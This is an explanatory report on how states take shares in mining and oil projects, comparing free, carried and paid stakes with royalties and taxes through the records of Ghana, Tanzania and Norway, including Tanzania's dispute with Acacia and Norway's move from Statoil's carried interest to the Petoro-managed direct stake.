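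A royalty can also close an old field early, because the owner stops producing when the price no longer covers costs plus the royalty. Boadway and Keen found it unclear how often this happens, because many mining laws let the government waive or defer the royalty in such cases.

A royalty is much harder to avoid than a free share. To collect a royalty, the treasury needs to know only how much the company extracted and what it was worth, while a free share depends on the company's calculation of its profit. Boadway and Keen (2014) point out in *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources* that this gives governments a reason to combine royalties with claims on profit.

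### Moving profit out of the state's reach

Suppose the company in the example is a subsidiary, and its parent finances the whole cost of 100 with a shareholder loan instead of share capital. After a discovery, the subsidiary sells the oil for 240, repays the 100 and pays 140 in interest. It has no profit left, so the state receives nothing from its free share, and the parent has the same 140 it would have had without a state share. A loan at 10 percent would generate enough interest to do this if it stayed outstanding for 14 years. Part of this interest may be a fair price for the parent's money, but a government official on the board will find it hard to tell how much.

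Some tax laws don't let a company deduct interest on debt above a certain multiple of its share capital, or interest above a percentage of its earnings, and may treat the excess as a dividend. These rules protect income tax revenue, but they help the state as a shareholder only if the company must then pay it part of that dividend. Under a rule like Tanzania's on loan notes, a state with a free 20 percent share could collect 28 of the 140 in interest, as much as it had lost in dividends.

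Whether paid equity is safer for the state than free equity depends on the legal form. Oil companies usually work through joint ventures in which each partner finances its own part and takes its own share of the oil, so a parent company's loan to one partner does not reduce the state's share. Mining companies more often set up a separate company, which pays dividends from what remains after interest. A state that has paid for shares in such a company is as exposed to shareholder loans as one with free shares, and it also has its own money at stake.

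Companies can reduce any profit-based claim by inflating their costs, and the incentive to do so grows with the state's share. If a company overpays a sister company by 10 for services, the sister company gains 10, but the group loses only the private share of that amount. The group therefore gains 2 at the state's expense when the state's share is 20 percent, and 9 when it is 90 percent. In Norway, the state's share from taxes and its direct stake together is between 78 and 91 percent.

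High state shares also encourage genuine spending that does little for the project. A company has reason to test new technology and train its staff in whichever country bears most of the cost. Even a stake that is neutral in theory can distort these decisions, because the company gets benefits elsewhere that the state does not share.

Lund sees a partial safeguard against overcharging in Norway's practice of licensing each field to several companies. An operator that overcharges the project also overcharges its private partners, who have reason to object. The partners are also more likely to approve a test they can all learn from, which spreads technology through the industry.

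### Changing the terms after the money is spent

Before the company drills, with a 1 in 4 chance of a discovery, the state can take at most 80 from a discovery, because the company needs the other 60 to pay for three dry holes. After a discovery, the exploration money is already spent. The company will develop the field as long as it keeps a little more than the 80 that development costs, so the state could take almost 160. Once the wells are running, the state could take almost all of the 240, since the example has no running costs.

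Writers on mining and oil call this the "obsolescing bargain", because the terms a government offers to attract a company no longer suit the government once the company has invested. If the state raised a free share from 20 to 60 percent after a discovery, it would take 84, and the company would have done better not to invest. A company that foresees this will not drill, even if the government's promise of 20 percent is sincere. Boadway and Keen note that this can happen without bad faith, because even a wholly well-meaning government's best policy changes once the investment is made. The temptation to change the terms is strongest when prices are high, and they cite events in Zambia, Ecuador and Venezuela in 2008.

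Governments can sign clauses that freeze the terms, but these have other problems, and a later parliament may override them. Lund instead suggests leaving existing licences alone and taking larger paid stakes only in new ones. The Sanders bill departs from this principle, and future investors in AI would have to consider whether Congress might raise its claim again.

Garnaut and Clunies Ross argued that a state with a stake has less reason to confiscate profits later, because it would be taking some of them from itself. The effect is modest for a minority holder. A state with a 20 percent stake that imposes a special tax of 10 loses 2 in dividends, for a net gain of 8.

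In a simplified model of a mining firm, Boadway and Keen found in 2014 that the problem of changing terms affects royalties but not taxes on resource rent, which is what is left after all costs. For example, if everyone expects the treasury to take 95 percent of a discovery, but it also pays 95 percent of the exploration and development costs, the company puts in a small amount for a small share and still drills every prospect worth drilling. A state with a royalty or a free share cannot reassure companies in this way, because it contributes nothing at the start. However, a 95 percent rate would also give companies a very strong incentive to inflate their costs.

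### Why an owner that pays nothing wants more projects

An owner that pays its share of the costs gains on average only if the whole project does, while an owner that pays nothing gains from any project that might succeed, however unlikely. With a 1 in 10 chance of success, the example prospect loses 4 on average. A state with a 20 percent paid stake would lose 0.8 of that and vote against drilling, as its partners would. A state would gain 2.8 on average with a free share and 3.2 with an exploration carry, so in both cases it would favor drilling.

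The terms that make the state keener to drill also make the company more reluctant. If the company decides, it turns down the 1 in 7 prospect, which is worth drilling, as well as the 1 in 10 prospect, which is not. Free and carried stakes therefore lead to fewer projects where private companies choose, and to more where the state can insist, for instance through drilling obligations in a licence or a state company that runs the field. Shareholder agreements may also give a carried state less say over a project's development, as Readhead and colleagues observe, which gives the company still more control over the decision.

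A state with a free share has less incentive to support a losing expansion when the company pays for it out of its own profits. Suppose the state holds 20 percent, and an expansion costs 50 and brings in 40 on average. If a profitable mine pays for it from earnings, the state's dividend falls by 10 and later rises by 8 on average, so the state loses along with the private owners. If the private owners put in new capital instead and the state's share is protected from dilution, the state gains 8 and they lose 18. This protection can also block a good expansion. If the expansion brought in 60, the state would gain 12 and the private owners would lose 2, so they would refuse to fund it.

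The state's incentives also depend on whether it has a claim on profit or on revenue. A free share of profit is worth nothing if a project is certain to lose money, so its holder has no reason to want such a project. A royalty holder does, because a field that costs 80 to develop and sells only 60 of oil would still pay about 7 at the 11.7 percent rate. A free profit share gives the state a reason to favour risky projects that could make a large profit, while a royalty gives it a reason to favour high production.

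Even a free share in a project is not entirely free to the state, because minerals extracted now cannot be extracted later. A government that cares about the distant future will count this as a loss and may prefer to wait. Boadway and Keen expect many poorer governments to give the future less weight than investors do, partly because their leaders may not be in office for long. Such governments will tend to want faster extraction.

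Private landowners in the United States are in a similar position, since they typically lease their land to oil companies for a royalty and pay none of the costs. *The Next New Thing*, an essay by a practising energy lawyer, describes a core conflict between landowners who want immediate development and companies that would often rather leave the oil in the ground until a better time. American courts have given landowners some power to insist by reading a duty to drill further wells into many leases. A royalty may also discourage drilling. In *Berry v. Wondra*, a Kansas case of 1952, the holder of an oil lease argued that he could not afford to drill more wells while somebody else held a royalty of three sixteenths on the output. This was a litigant's excuse, not a finding by the court, but the arithmetic supports it. In the example, a royalty of that size would take 45 from a discovery and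 rule out every prospect with a chance of success below about 1 in 6.

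## What free stakes have paid in Ghana and Tanzania

A company that receives a mining lease in Ghana normally issues 10 percent of its shares to the Ministry of Finance, which then collects a tenth of any dividend the company declares. Two large producers have other terms. Newmont pays 10 percent of its net cash flow, under the agreement described earlier, and AngloGold Ashanti gave the state a small holding in its global parent company instead of shares in its Ghanaian mines. Tanzania's free share is at least 16 percent. Treasury receipts are the most direct evidence of what a free share brings in for either country.

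### Ghana's dividends to 2020

In May 2018 Ghana's vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, called the state's 10 percent stake in mining companies "virtually useless". The dividends since 2012 were largely "a matrix of zeros", according to the Presidency of Ghana's *Ghana's 10% Carried Interest In Mining Companies Is Virtually Useless* (2018).

The yearly totals were small but mostly above zero. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is an international scheme under which governments and companies publish what they receive and pay. Its report on Ghana for 2017 and 2018 lists mining dividends of 31 million cedis in 2014, 49 million in 2015 and none in 2016. For 2017 and 2018, it lists payments by company.

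| Millions of cedis | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Fields, Tarkwa mine | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Gold Fields, Damang mine | 0 | 4.9 |
| Chirano | 0 | 61.9 |
| Ghana Manganese | 2.8 | 0 |
| AngloGold Ashanti (parent company) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Five other companies with state shares | 0 | 0 |
| **All dividends** | **29.6** | **112.1** |
| Royalties | 652.9 | 646.9 |
| Corporate tax | 723.8 | 877.5 |

The Ghanaian state held free shares in nine mining companies, of which two paid a dividend in 2017 and three in 2018. The same report reproduces a finance ministry figure of 91.5 million cedis for 2017, three times the total in its table, and does not explain the difference.

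A 10 percent share could not have brought in as much as Ghana's 35 percent corporate tax. Out of every 100 of profit, the tax takes 35 and leaves 65 for the shareholders. If the company pays out all of that, the state's tenth is 6.5, about 19 percent of the tax. Actual dividends came to 4 percent of corporate tax in 2017 and 13 percent in 2018. This comparison is rough because the state had no shares in some of the mines that paid the tax.

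NRGI's report *Ghana's Gold Mining Revenues* (Malden and Osei 2018) reached a milder verdict than Bawumia. It studied the payments that companies listed in Canada must disclose by law. In 2017 these companies paid Ghana about $58 million in royalties and $17 million in taxes, and no dividends. Gold Fields, which disclosed its payments voluntarily, paid $60.5 million in corporate tax, $36.9 million in royalties and $5.9 million in dividends. The report concluded that the government may want to reconsider the shares if they are mainly meant to raise revenue. It did not find Ghana's terms poor overall, since NRGI's model of a typical gold mine estimates that the state receives just over half of the profit if officials enforce the rules.

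Bawumia found it suspicious that companies reported no profit yet kept mining. This can happen without deceit, because a mine that covers its running costs is worth keeping open even if it never earns back its construction costs. New mines also take years to earn back their costs. The feasibility study for the Asanko mine, which opened in 2016, projected that it would pay no corporate tax until 2023.

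The Ghanaian government's mining dividends fell to 38 million cedis in 2019 and rose to 225 million in 2020, mostly from Newmont, Chirano and Tarkwa, according to Norvan Reports' *Mining sector dividend payments to govt increase to GHS 224m in 2020*. These dividends vary too much for a finance ministry to plan a budget around them.

### How profit disappears before the dividend

A mine's parent company controls several of the deductions that come before a dividend. Suppose a Ghanaian mine sells gold worth $300 million in a year and spends $145 million on running costs. It pays a 5 percent royalty and the 35 percent tax on profits. The table adds four deductions one after another and shows what the state receives, in millions of dollars. (It leaves out depreciation and the taxes that Ghana withholds from interest and dividends.)

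| Step | Royalty | Profit tax | State's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays out all its profit | 15 | 49 | 9.1 |
| It pays its parent $30 million in interest | 15 | 38.5 | 7.2 |
| It also pays its parent a $10 million management fee | 15 | 35 | 6.5 |
| It sells the gold to a sister company for $280 million | 14 | 28.4 | 5.3 |
| It keeps the remaining profit for an expansion | 14 | 28.4 | 0 |

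At the end the royalty has lost 7 percent, the profit tax 42 percent and the dividend everything.

Interest on shareholder loans is often the largest deduction and, as the previous section showed, can absorb a project's entire profit. Management fees pay for head-office services such as engineering, purchasing and insurance. These services may be real, but nobody else sells quite the same ones, so tax inspectors have no market price for comparison. Sales to a sister company are easier to check when the product is refined gold, which has a published price. But many mines export concentrate, a partly processed ore, and officials have to test it to find out how much gold it contains.

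A company can also withhold dividends without any manipulation, by reinvesting its profits, and a shareholder with 10 percent of the votes cannot make it pay them out. In 2017 the mining company Golden Star was spending cash to move two Ghanaian mines from open pits to underground work. The state keeps its 10 percent stake in the enlarged mines, so it may gain later. According to Pulse Live's *Ghana lost $14.2 million from six mining companies*, the campaign group iWatch Africa complained that six companies had declared profits but paid Ghana no dividend by October 2018. The group counted this as a loss of $14.2 million. The EITI table lists two of the six, Chirano and Gold Fields' Damang mine, as payers for 2018, so they may have paid later in the year.

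Newmont's terms remove the last step in the table because its payment depends on cash flow, not on a board declaring a dividend. Spending on expansion can still reduce the payment if the agreement counts it as a cost.

### Ghana's dividends since gold became expensive

Ghana's dividends from its free shares reached 1.03 billion cedis in 2024, the news site MyJoyOnline reported. That was more than seven times the 2023 figure, according to Oduro-Mensah (2025) in *Ghana's mining sector posts record GH₵17.7bn revenue in 2024*. The cedi had lost about two thirds of its value since 2018, so in dollars the dividends rose from about $24 million in 2018 to about $70 million in 2024. Over the same period, the average gold price rose from about $1,270 to about $2,400 an ounce. Dividends were still only 6 percent of what the industry paid the state in 2024.

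Ghana's mining industry made total payments of 24.22 billion cedis in 2025, according to Ghana News Agency's *Ghana's Gold output surges 23 per cent to nearly 6m ounces* (2026). Ghanaian Times' *Mining industry to record stronger output this year* puts taxes at 23.11 billion, so the remaining 1.11 billion should be dividends. But Newmont alone paid 1.83 billion cedis that year for the state's carried interest, according to Ghana News Agency's *Newmont pays over GH₵12 billion taxes in 2025* (2026). The industry may count Newmont's payment in a category other than dividends because it is a share of cash flow. If so, the state received about 2.9 billion cedis from its stakes in 2025, a little over half of the 5.43 billion it received in royalties. That would be by far the most its stakes have paid in any year on record.

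Newmont's payment for the carried interest was larger than its royalties of 1.63 billion cedis but much smaller than its corporate tax of 5.38 billion. Newmont also paid 3.03 billion cedis in capital gains tax when it sold its Akyem mine in April 2025. The World Bank expects a state's best chance of a large payment to come when a mine changes hands, and Ghana received its payment from the Akyem sale through a tax.

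The Edikan mine in Ghana, owned by the Australian company Perseus, shows how long a free share can take to pay. Edikan began producing in 2012, but its first dividend was for the 2024 financial year, and the state's 10 percent share of it was about $5 million. In September 2026 the state received another $35 million (Agyemang 2026, *Government receives US$ 35 million dividend from Perseus Mining Ghana Limited*). By June 2026 the mine had also paid $229 million in royalties and $367 million in corporate tax and a related levy. The state's two dividends together equal about 7 percent of those royalties and taxes.

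These figures weaken Bawumia's verdict. When prices are high, the free share brings in substantial revenue, and unlike a flat royalty, it takes more when profits are higher. But it raised little in the years when Ghana most needed the money, including during its 2022 debt crisis.

Ghana's mining act of 2006 allowed a royalty of 3 to 6 percent, and mines mostly paid the minimum until parliament fixed the rate at 5 percent in 2010. To capture more of the boom, the government introduced a royalty in 2026 that rises with the gold price, from 5 percent at $1,900 an ounce to 12 percent at $4,500, according to GHEITI (2026), the Ghanaian branch of the EITI. Three companies with earlier agreements, including Gold Fields, are exempt. Royalties brought in 7.82 billion cedis in the first nine months of 2026, 44 percent more than in all of 2025 (The Herald Ghana, *Ghana earns GH¢7.82bn in mining royalties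 after regime review*, 2026).

A draft mining bill in Ghana would let the state demand a further free share, for control rather than income. This special share would carry a veto over some major transactions, according to MiningMX's *Ghana mining bill seeks wider state powers* (2026).

Ghana's mining revenue looks low beside Botswana's, which comes largely from owning half of its diamond company. Ghana's Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that Ghana would have collected five times as much from mining in 2025 at Botswana's average rate (Ambolley 2026, *Ghana loses $6.56bn in mining revenue*). Few gold mines are as profitable as Botswana's diamond mines, so the estimate overstates what Ghana could have collected.

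### Tanzania's dispute with Acacia

Tanzania obtained its free share through a dispute. Its government had held stakes in mines since the 1990s but had gained little from them. Lobe, Nhleko and Mtegha (2019), in *Evaluation of Government Equity Participation in the Minerals Sector of Tanzania*, found secret agreements and inconsistent payments of tax and royalties between 1996 and 2015.

Acacia Mining, a London-listed company in which Canada's Barrick Gold held 64 percent, ran three of Tanzania's main gold mines. Between 2010 and 2013 it paid its shareholders about $412 million while declaring losses at its Tanzanian mines. In 2016 a Tanzanian tax tribunal ruled that it owed $41 million in tax on those dividends.

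In March 2017 the government of President John Magufuli banned the export of concentrate. An official committee then accused Acacia of declaring only a fraction of the gold in its containers, which Acacia denied. In July parliament passed the law that created the free 16 percent share and protected it from dilution. The same month, the tax authority sent Acacia a bill for $190 billion, with $40 billion in unpaid tax and $150 billion in penalties and interest. The bill was more than three times Tanzania's yearly economic output. Acacia's sales in 2016 were about $1 billion.

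Barrick took over the negotiations, and in October 2017 it announced the outline of a settlement. Tanzania would receive $300 million, 16 percent of each mine and half of the mines' "economic benefits". Barrick bought out Acacia's other shareholders in 2019, and both sides signed the final agreement in January 2020. Barrick paid $100 million that year and agreed to pay the rest in yearly instalments.

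The settlement was less than 0.2 percent of the claim. Neither figure measures how much tax Acacia had avoided, because the claim was far larger than anything the mines could have earned, and the company settled under pressure from an export ban that was reducing its sales.

### The 50-50 split

Tanzania's 16 percent stake paid its first dividend, $40 million, in October 2020. Dividends count towards the government's half of the economic benefits, so the payment is a poor measure of Tanzania's revenue.

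Thomas Scurfield of NRGI reconstructed the formula from the one published agreement and interviews with officials. The economic benefits are the government's revenues from the mine, excluding value-added tax, plus everything the shareholders receive as dividends, loan repayments and returned capital. Each side adds up what it has received since the licence began, with no allowance for interest. Sharing begins once the mine should have recovered its exploration and construction costs, a date that seems to come from the mine's plan rather than its actual results. After that, whichever side has received more than half of the total at the end of a year must compensate the other.

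Suppose that by then the government has received $180 million in royalties, taxes and dividends, and the private owners $120 million. Half of the total is $150 million, so the government owes $30 million. It can pay that in cash, but it is more likely to reduce the mine's next tax bills. If the next year would otherwise bring another $60 million to the government and $40 million to the owners, the total reaches $400 million and the government's half is $200 million. It has already received $180 million, so it collects $20 million of the $60 million.

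Scurfield expects real mines to be close to this example, because Tanzania's ordinary taxes, royalties and free shares already take more than half of an average mine's profit. In the model of a new gold mine in *Equitable Sharing of Mining Profits* (Scurfield 2023), the formula never increases the government's revenue. Ecuador and the Philippines also promise their governments at least half, but neither government has to give anything back when it receives more. *A Guaranteed Profit Share for Government* (Scurfield 2022) compares the three systems and finds that only Tanzania's reduces the state's income from an average mine.

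Once the government reaches its ceiling, the free share adds nothing, because each extra dollar of dividends reduces tax by a dollar. Tanzania's claim on part of the interest from shareholder loans has the same problem.

The ceiling also makes royalties depend on profit. In Scurfield's model, a mine with low profits produces gold for two years without paying the government anything. Companies also gain more from inflating their costs when the ceiling applies. Under Tanzania's 30 percent profit tax and a 16 percent free share, inventing $10 million of costs reduces the state's revenue by about $4.1 million. At the ceiling, the reduction is $5 million.

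The formula has some advantages. Scurfield estimates that the government still receives about 54 percent of the value of an average new mine, because it is paid earlier than the owners. Investors seem to like the arrangement, and a lower take could bring in enough extra mines to raise total revenue. The risks are also smaller at Barrick's mines, which were already producing when the company and the government agreed the split. Tanzania has since made similar deals for other mines, including a 55-45 split in its favour with Petra Diamonds. It has not published their terms, although its law requires disclosure. Scurfield thinks new mines would do better under the ordinary taxes, with a royalty that varies with prices and a cap on the interest rate of shareholder loans.

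### What the payment records leave out

Payment records show how much cash a government received, but not what it gave up to get the shares. Gold Fields signed an agreement with Ghana in 2016 that lowered its corporate tax from 35 to 32.5 percent and replaced its 5 percent royalty with one of 3 to 5 percent, depending on the gold price. The state kept its 10 percent share of both Gold Fields mines. The receipts don't show whether Ghana could have had higher taxes by asking for fewer shares. The trade is explicit in Tanzania, where, under FAOLEX's *Mining (State Participation) Regulations, 2020* (2020), since repealed and replaced, the government reviewed companies' tax breaks every two years to adjust its shareholding.

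The records also don't show what a free share costs investors, but one recent deal gives some idea. In Ghana's Ewoyaa lithium project, the state negotiated a free 13 percent stake and bought another 6 percent for $27.9 million, according to NRGI's *Assessing the Fiscal Regime in Ghana's Lithium Agreement* (2024). At that price the free stake was worth about $60 million, which the other owners gave up before the mine had sold anything.

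The receipts also don't show mines that investors decided not to build, and output figures are a poor guide to them. Ghana's gold production rose 23 percent in 2025, but most of its large mines produced less, and much of the growth came from small-scale miners, who give the state no shares.

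## Norway's move from a carried stake to paying its own share

Ghana and Tanzania take their mining shares without paying for them. Norway started in a similar way in the 1970s, when foreign oil companies paid its state company's exploration costs. Norway later gave up that privilege, and the state now pays its part of every well and platform in which it holds a direct stake. In 2025 those stakes brought in NOK 243 billion after costs (about $26 billion), according to Petoro, the state company that manages them.

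### Statoil's carried half

The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, founded the oil company Statoil in 1972. Negotiations over the area that turned out to hold Statfjord, one of the largest fields in the North Sea, gave the company a right to half of each new licence without risk, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum (2019). Statoil could take up this option until a year after a discovery was declared commercial. Until it did, it paid nothing and the other companies paid double, so a company with 10 percent of the licence paid 20 percent of the exploration costs. If they found nothing worth developing, Statoil could leave.

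Statoil and its partners found a great deal of oil at Statfjord. In June 1975 the Storting voted that Statoil should keep its half of the Norwegian part of the field. Statoil then began to pay its share of the costs, and once the field was producing, its partners could recover what they had advanced, as the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Storting confirms Statoil's holding* (2019) explains.

These were harsh terms for an ordinary prospect. In the earlier example, a prospect costs 20 to explore and 80 to develop, and its oil sells for 240. If the state takes a carried half and repays its share of the exploration money without interest, the companies make 70 from a discovery and lose 20 on a dry hole. They would drill only if the chance of success were better than about 1 in 4.5, compared with 1 in 8 under a paid stake.

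Norway could ask for so much because its waters were unusually promising. Statfjord lay close to Brent, a giant field on the British side of the border, and the oil price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Some licences in the next round went further, with a sliding scale that could raise Statoil's holding to as much as 80 percent as more oil was extracted, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. Companies therefore kept a smaller share of larger fields. Most of these licences also let Statoil take over as operator after eight years. Lund describes the shares as a deliberate way of building up Statoil, which had no track record that could have earned them.

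### The 1984 compromise

By the early 1980s Statoil dominated Norwegian oil, and its income was becoming large relative to the economy. According to Petoro, the government of Kåre Willoch, a Conservative, disliked the risk of having such a young company handle so much of the state's revenue. Kvadsheim's *From Statoil to the State* recounts that critics also feared Statoil would overinvest and build an empire at the public's expense. In 1984 the government and the opposition Labour Party agreed to move about half of Statoil's licence interests, a change Norwegians call "clipping Statoil's wings", into a portfolio that the state would own directly, the State's Direct Financial Interest (SDFI).

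The state paid heavily for its new portfolio. At the start of 1985, Statoil's share of the Gullfaks field dropped from 85 to 12 percent, and the state took the other 73 percent. The partners had already invested NOK 9.3 billion there, so the state had to cover NOK 6.8 billion of past spending, more than NOK 20 billion in 2022 prices. Statoil's cash flow improved at first, because many of the fields in which it gave up shares were still under construction. The SDFI ran deficits for four years in a row, and its total receipts overtook its total spending only in 1996. A government could have copied the arrangement only if it could borrow through those eleven years and its voters would tolerate them.

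In 1987 Statoil's expansion of its Mongstad refinery ran about NOK 6 billion over budget, which gave the company's critics some support. The government replaced the board, and Arve Johnsen, who had led Statoil since its founding, left.

### The end of the carry

Norway abolished the exploration carry in 1992 and the sliding scale, for new licences, in 1993. Lund describes both changes as part of a deliberate move, begun in 1986, towards a neutral system, but Norway also had little choice. It was entering the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's market rules to some non-EU countries, and those rules required it to put Statoil on an equal footing with other companies. So the state started paying the same percentage of all costs as it took of all income, which makes a stake neutral.

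In 2001 the government listed Statoil's shares in Oslo and New York. Statoil had managed the SDFI until then, and the state did not want a partly private company to continue doing so. The Storting therefore created Petoro, a wholly state-owned company, to take over. The state still owns about two thirds of Statoil, which renamed itself Equinor in 2018.

### How the paid stake works now

At the end of 2025, Petoro had only 79 employees and a budget of NOK 452 million, and managed a portfolio with interests in 187 production licences and about 30 percent of Norway's reserves. It never operates a field. When an operator issues a cash call, Petoro pays the state's part from the Treasury's accounts, and the income from the fields goes back to the Treasury. Because the money runs through the state budget, Petoro never needs to raise capital and cannot keep its profits. In 2025 the state's shares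 required NOK 29 billion of investment and almost NOK 2.4 billion of exploration spending. Petoro took part in 11 exploration wells, six of which found oil or gas.

Petoro votes in each licence, but rules limit what its votes can do. Kvadsheim explains in *Counting majorities at Gullfaks* that a decision normally needs the support of at least two companies that together hold half of the licence. In licences awarded since 1994, Petoro and Equinor cannot form a majority by themselves unless they are the only partners. Norway added this rule to comply with an EU directive, because the state owns all of Petoro and most of Equinor. Older licences keep the older rules. At Gullfaks, which dates from 1978, Equinor (51 percent) and Petoro (30 percent) can still overrule the Austrian company OMV (19 percent), which would have a veto under a modern licence. Such votes are rare, because partners usually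 seek consensus and Petoro almost always sides with the operator.

The standard contract also gives Petoro no vote when the partners choose suppliers and no right to information about the choice, according to Norskpetroleum's *Agreement concerning petroleum activities*. This prevents the state from using its shares to steer contracts to favoured firms. Petoro may object to a decision that breaks the licence's conditions on the state's finances or on how fast to deplete the field, but the partners can carry out the decision anyway if nobody takes it to the Ministry of Energy within four weeks.

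The state puts all its net income from petroleum, including the cash from the SDFI, into the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund. The fund invests only outside Norway. It was worth NOK 22,014 billion at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about NOK 4 million for each Norwegian. A fiscal rule limits government withdrawals over time to the fund's expected real return, currently about 3 percent a year. High gas prices therefore raise the fund's value at once but public spending only slowly.

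### How much the ownership adds to the taxes

Oil companies in Norway pay a combined tax rate of 78 percent on their profits. The state's direct share of a licence, the SDFI, varies from nothing to 58 percent and is not taxed. Where the state owns 58 percent, it also collects 78 percent of the remaining 42 in tax, for a total of about 91 percent. Lund therefore puts the government take at between 78 and 91 percent. The authorities set the state's share when they award each licence, usually higher where the prospects look better, so the SDFI works somewhat like a tax with a separate rate for every licence.

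Of the NOK 978 billion that the state received from petroleum in 2023, 64 percent came from taxes and fees, 28 percent from the SDFI and 8 percent from Equinor's dividends, according to Rystad Energy's *Verdivurdering av Statens direkte økonomiske engasjement (SDØE), 2024* (2024).

Even the 28 percent overstates what the state gains by owning its shares. If private companies had held the same shares in 2025, they would have paid tax of around 78 percent on roughly the same cash flow, and the state would have collected some NOK 190 billion without owning anything. On that estimate, ownership added about NOK 53 billion to the state's income, and part of this is a return on capital that the state had invested in earlier years. (The estimate is rough because taxable profit and cash flow differ from year to year.)

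Norway's ownership stake adds little to state income beyond what tax would collect, because the tax already takes so much of the profit. Under a 21 percent profit tax, the US federal rate, the same shares would add almost four fifths of their cash flow to the treasury's income. Norway's paid stake has earned a great deal, but most of that money would have reached the state through tax.

Ownership also gives the state a partner's vote, and Petoro has no tax position to protect when it votes. Norway's tax is close to neutral, but the rules create small distortions in practice. Kvadsheim, in *Petoro is more than a tax*, argues that Petoro can steer decisions back towards projects that are profitable before tax. He acknowledges that its effect on any particular field is hard to determine, since partners seldom make their disagreements public.

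### Pricing the oil and the portfolio

Since the 1970s, Norway has countered transfer pricing with an official reference price for oil, the norm price. The Petroleum Price Council sets it after the sales, at the price unrelated buyers and sellers would have agreed on, and companies pay tax on their oil at that price regardless of their invoices. Selling cheaply to a sister company, as the mine did in the Ghanaian example, would not reduce their tax. Natural gas has no norm price, so inspectors still have to check the terms of gas sales between related companies.

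The norm price protects the tax on private companies' oil, but the state's own oil faces a different risk. Equinor buys all of it and sells the state's gas together with its own. If Equinor paid too little, about a third of the gain would go to its private shareholders. Petoro's job includes checking that the state gets its proper share of revenues and bears only its proper share of costs, and the accounting firm PwC found its controls satisfactory in 2025. But under its articles of association, Petoro must also consider the state's interests as a whole, including its stake in Equinor. Kvadsheim points out that no other company on the Norwegian shelf has to consider a competitor's profits.

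Sales of the state's shares are rare, partly because it is hard to know a fair price. The largest took place around the listing of Statoil in 2001, when the state sold 21.5 percent of the SDFI. Statoil bought 15 percent, and Norsk Hydro and other companies bought 6.5 percent. The state owned Statoil at the time of the sale, so a low price would have hurt the state only if the outside investors who bought into Statoil shortly afterward paid too little for their shares. A low price in the sale to the other companies would mostly have been a real loss to the state.

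The government has had the portfolio valued regularly since 2003, usually by consultants. Wood Mackenzie's *Valuation of State Direct Financial Interest, 2010* (2010) put it at NOK 865 billion. At the oil and gas prices the government had assumed two years earlier, the portfolio would have been worth only NOK 530 billion, with the same fields and costs. The consultants had expected the state to receive NOK 304 billion in cash in total over 2008 and 2009, but it received 275 billion.

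Rystad Energy valued the State's Direct Financial Interest (SDØE) at NOK 1,486 billion at the start of 2024. For 2026 the ministry asked Petoro, which manages the portfolio, to value it. Petoro's *Verdivurdering av statens direkte økonomiske engasjement (SDØE), 2026* (2026) estimates its value at NOK 1,409 billion. If prices are 30 percent higher or lower than assumed, the estimate becomes NOK 1,960 billion or NOK 857 billion. That range is very wide for a portfolio made up mostly of producing fields with measured reserves, whose output sells on open markets.

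Rystad Energy says these estimates measure future cash flows to a state that pays no tax, so none of them is a sale price. A company that paid 78 percent tax on the same income would value the portfolio at very roughly NOK 310 billion.

### Separate roles for the state

When the Storting founded Statoil in 1972, it also set up the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, a technical regulator. A ministry would make policy, the directorate would collect data and supervise the companies, and Statoil would operate commercially. These roles are still separate, but are now split among more bodies. The Ministry of Energy awards licences and approves development plans, with advice from the directorate (now the Norwegian Offshore Directorate). The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries owns Petoro, and the Ministry of Finance handles the taxes.

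In its first decades, this separation was weaker than it looked on paper. The 1984 compromise took licence shares from Statoil but left it managing them, and Statoil could ask the ministry for permission to count the state's votes along with its own. Kvadsheim concludes that little changed in practice at Gullfaks, except that Statoil now needed the government's approval to use the votes. But Statoil could no longer reinvest the income from the transferred shares, and the Storting had to decide openly how much to spend on them.

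Politicians stepped in when Statoil became too powerful, and this seems to have mattered most. PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford University, draws this lesson from a study by Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad. It calls the history "messy and political" but credits Norway with a system that could restrain Statoil's excesses at a few important moments. Norway had a competent civil service and strong political parties before it found oil, which is one reason attempts to copy its model elsewhere have had mixed results.

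The Storting has kept Petoro's task narrow. In 2024 two opposition parties proposed letting the company invest in offshore wind, and the Storting rejected the proposal. The energy minister said the change would reduce control over how Norway spends its oil money. If Petoro could put its income into projects that lose money, it would in effect be spending from the oil fund outside the fiscal rule.

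### The Iran bribery case

Lund noted in 2014 that corruption had played no known role in Norway's licence awards, even though officials choose the winners at their discretion instead of holding auctions. The worst corruption case involving Norway's oil industry happened abroad. In 2002 Statoil, which wanted to help develop the huge South Pars gas field off Iran, agreed to pay $15.2 million to a consultancy that served as a channel to an Iranian official. It had paid $5.2 million when the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* revealed the contract in September 2003. Statoil's chairman and its chief executive, Olav Fjell, resigned.

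Statoil accepted a Norwegian fine of NOK 20 million in 2004. Two years later it admitted to US prosecutors that it had paid bribes and agreed to penalties of $21 million, with credit for the Norwegian fine. The United States had jurisdiction because Statoil's shares traded in New York.

The Norwegian state owned a large majority of Statoil at the time, but this did not prevent the payments. A newspaper exposed them, and the heavier punishment came from a foreign government that could act only because Norway had sold some of its shares. The case is evidence that listing a state company's shares can add outside scrutiny. It has little bearing on the SDFI, which holds shares only in Norway and negotiates no contracts abroad.

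### Slow licensing and limits on production

Norway opened its waters quickly at first, despite its reputation for caution. In its first licensing round, in 1965, it offered 278 blocks and awarded 78 of them to oil companies, according to Energy Voice. It slowed down in the following decade, awarding just 30 blocks between November 1974 and June 1978, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum (2017). In 1974 the government also proposed a moderate pace of extraction, with a guideline of 90 million tonnes of oil and gas a year, because it feared that a rush of money would damage the rest of the economy.

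The guideline did not last. Production passed 90 million tonnes around 1990 and had more than doubled by 2004. Norway has limited output for short periods to support the oil price, most recently in 2020 and sometimes alongside the OPEC countries. Petoro reports that Norway has produced only 56 percent of its estimated resources after more than fifty years.

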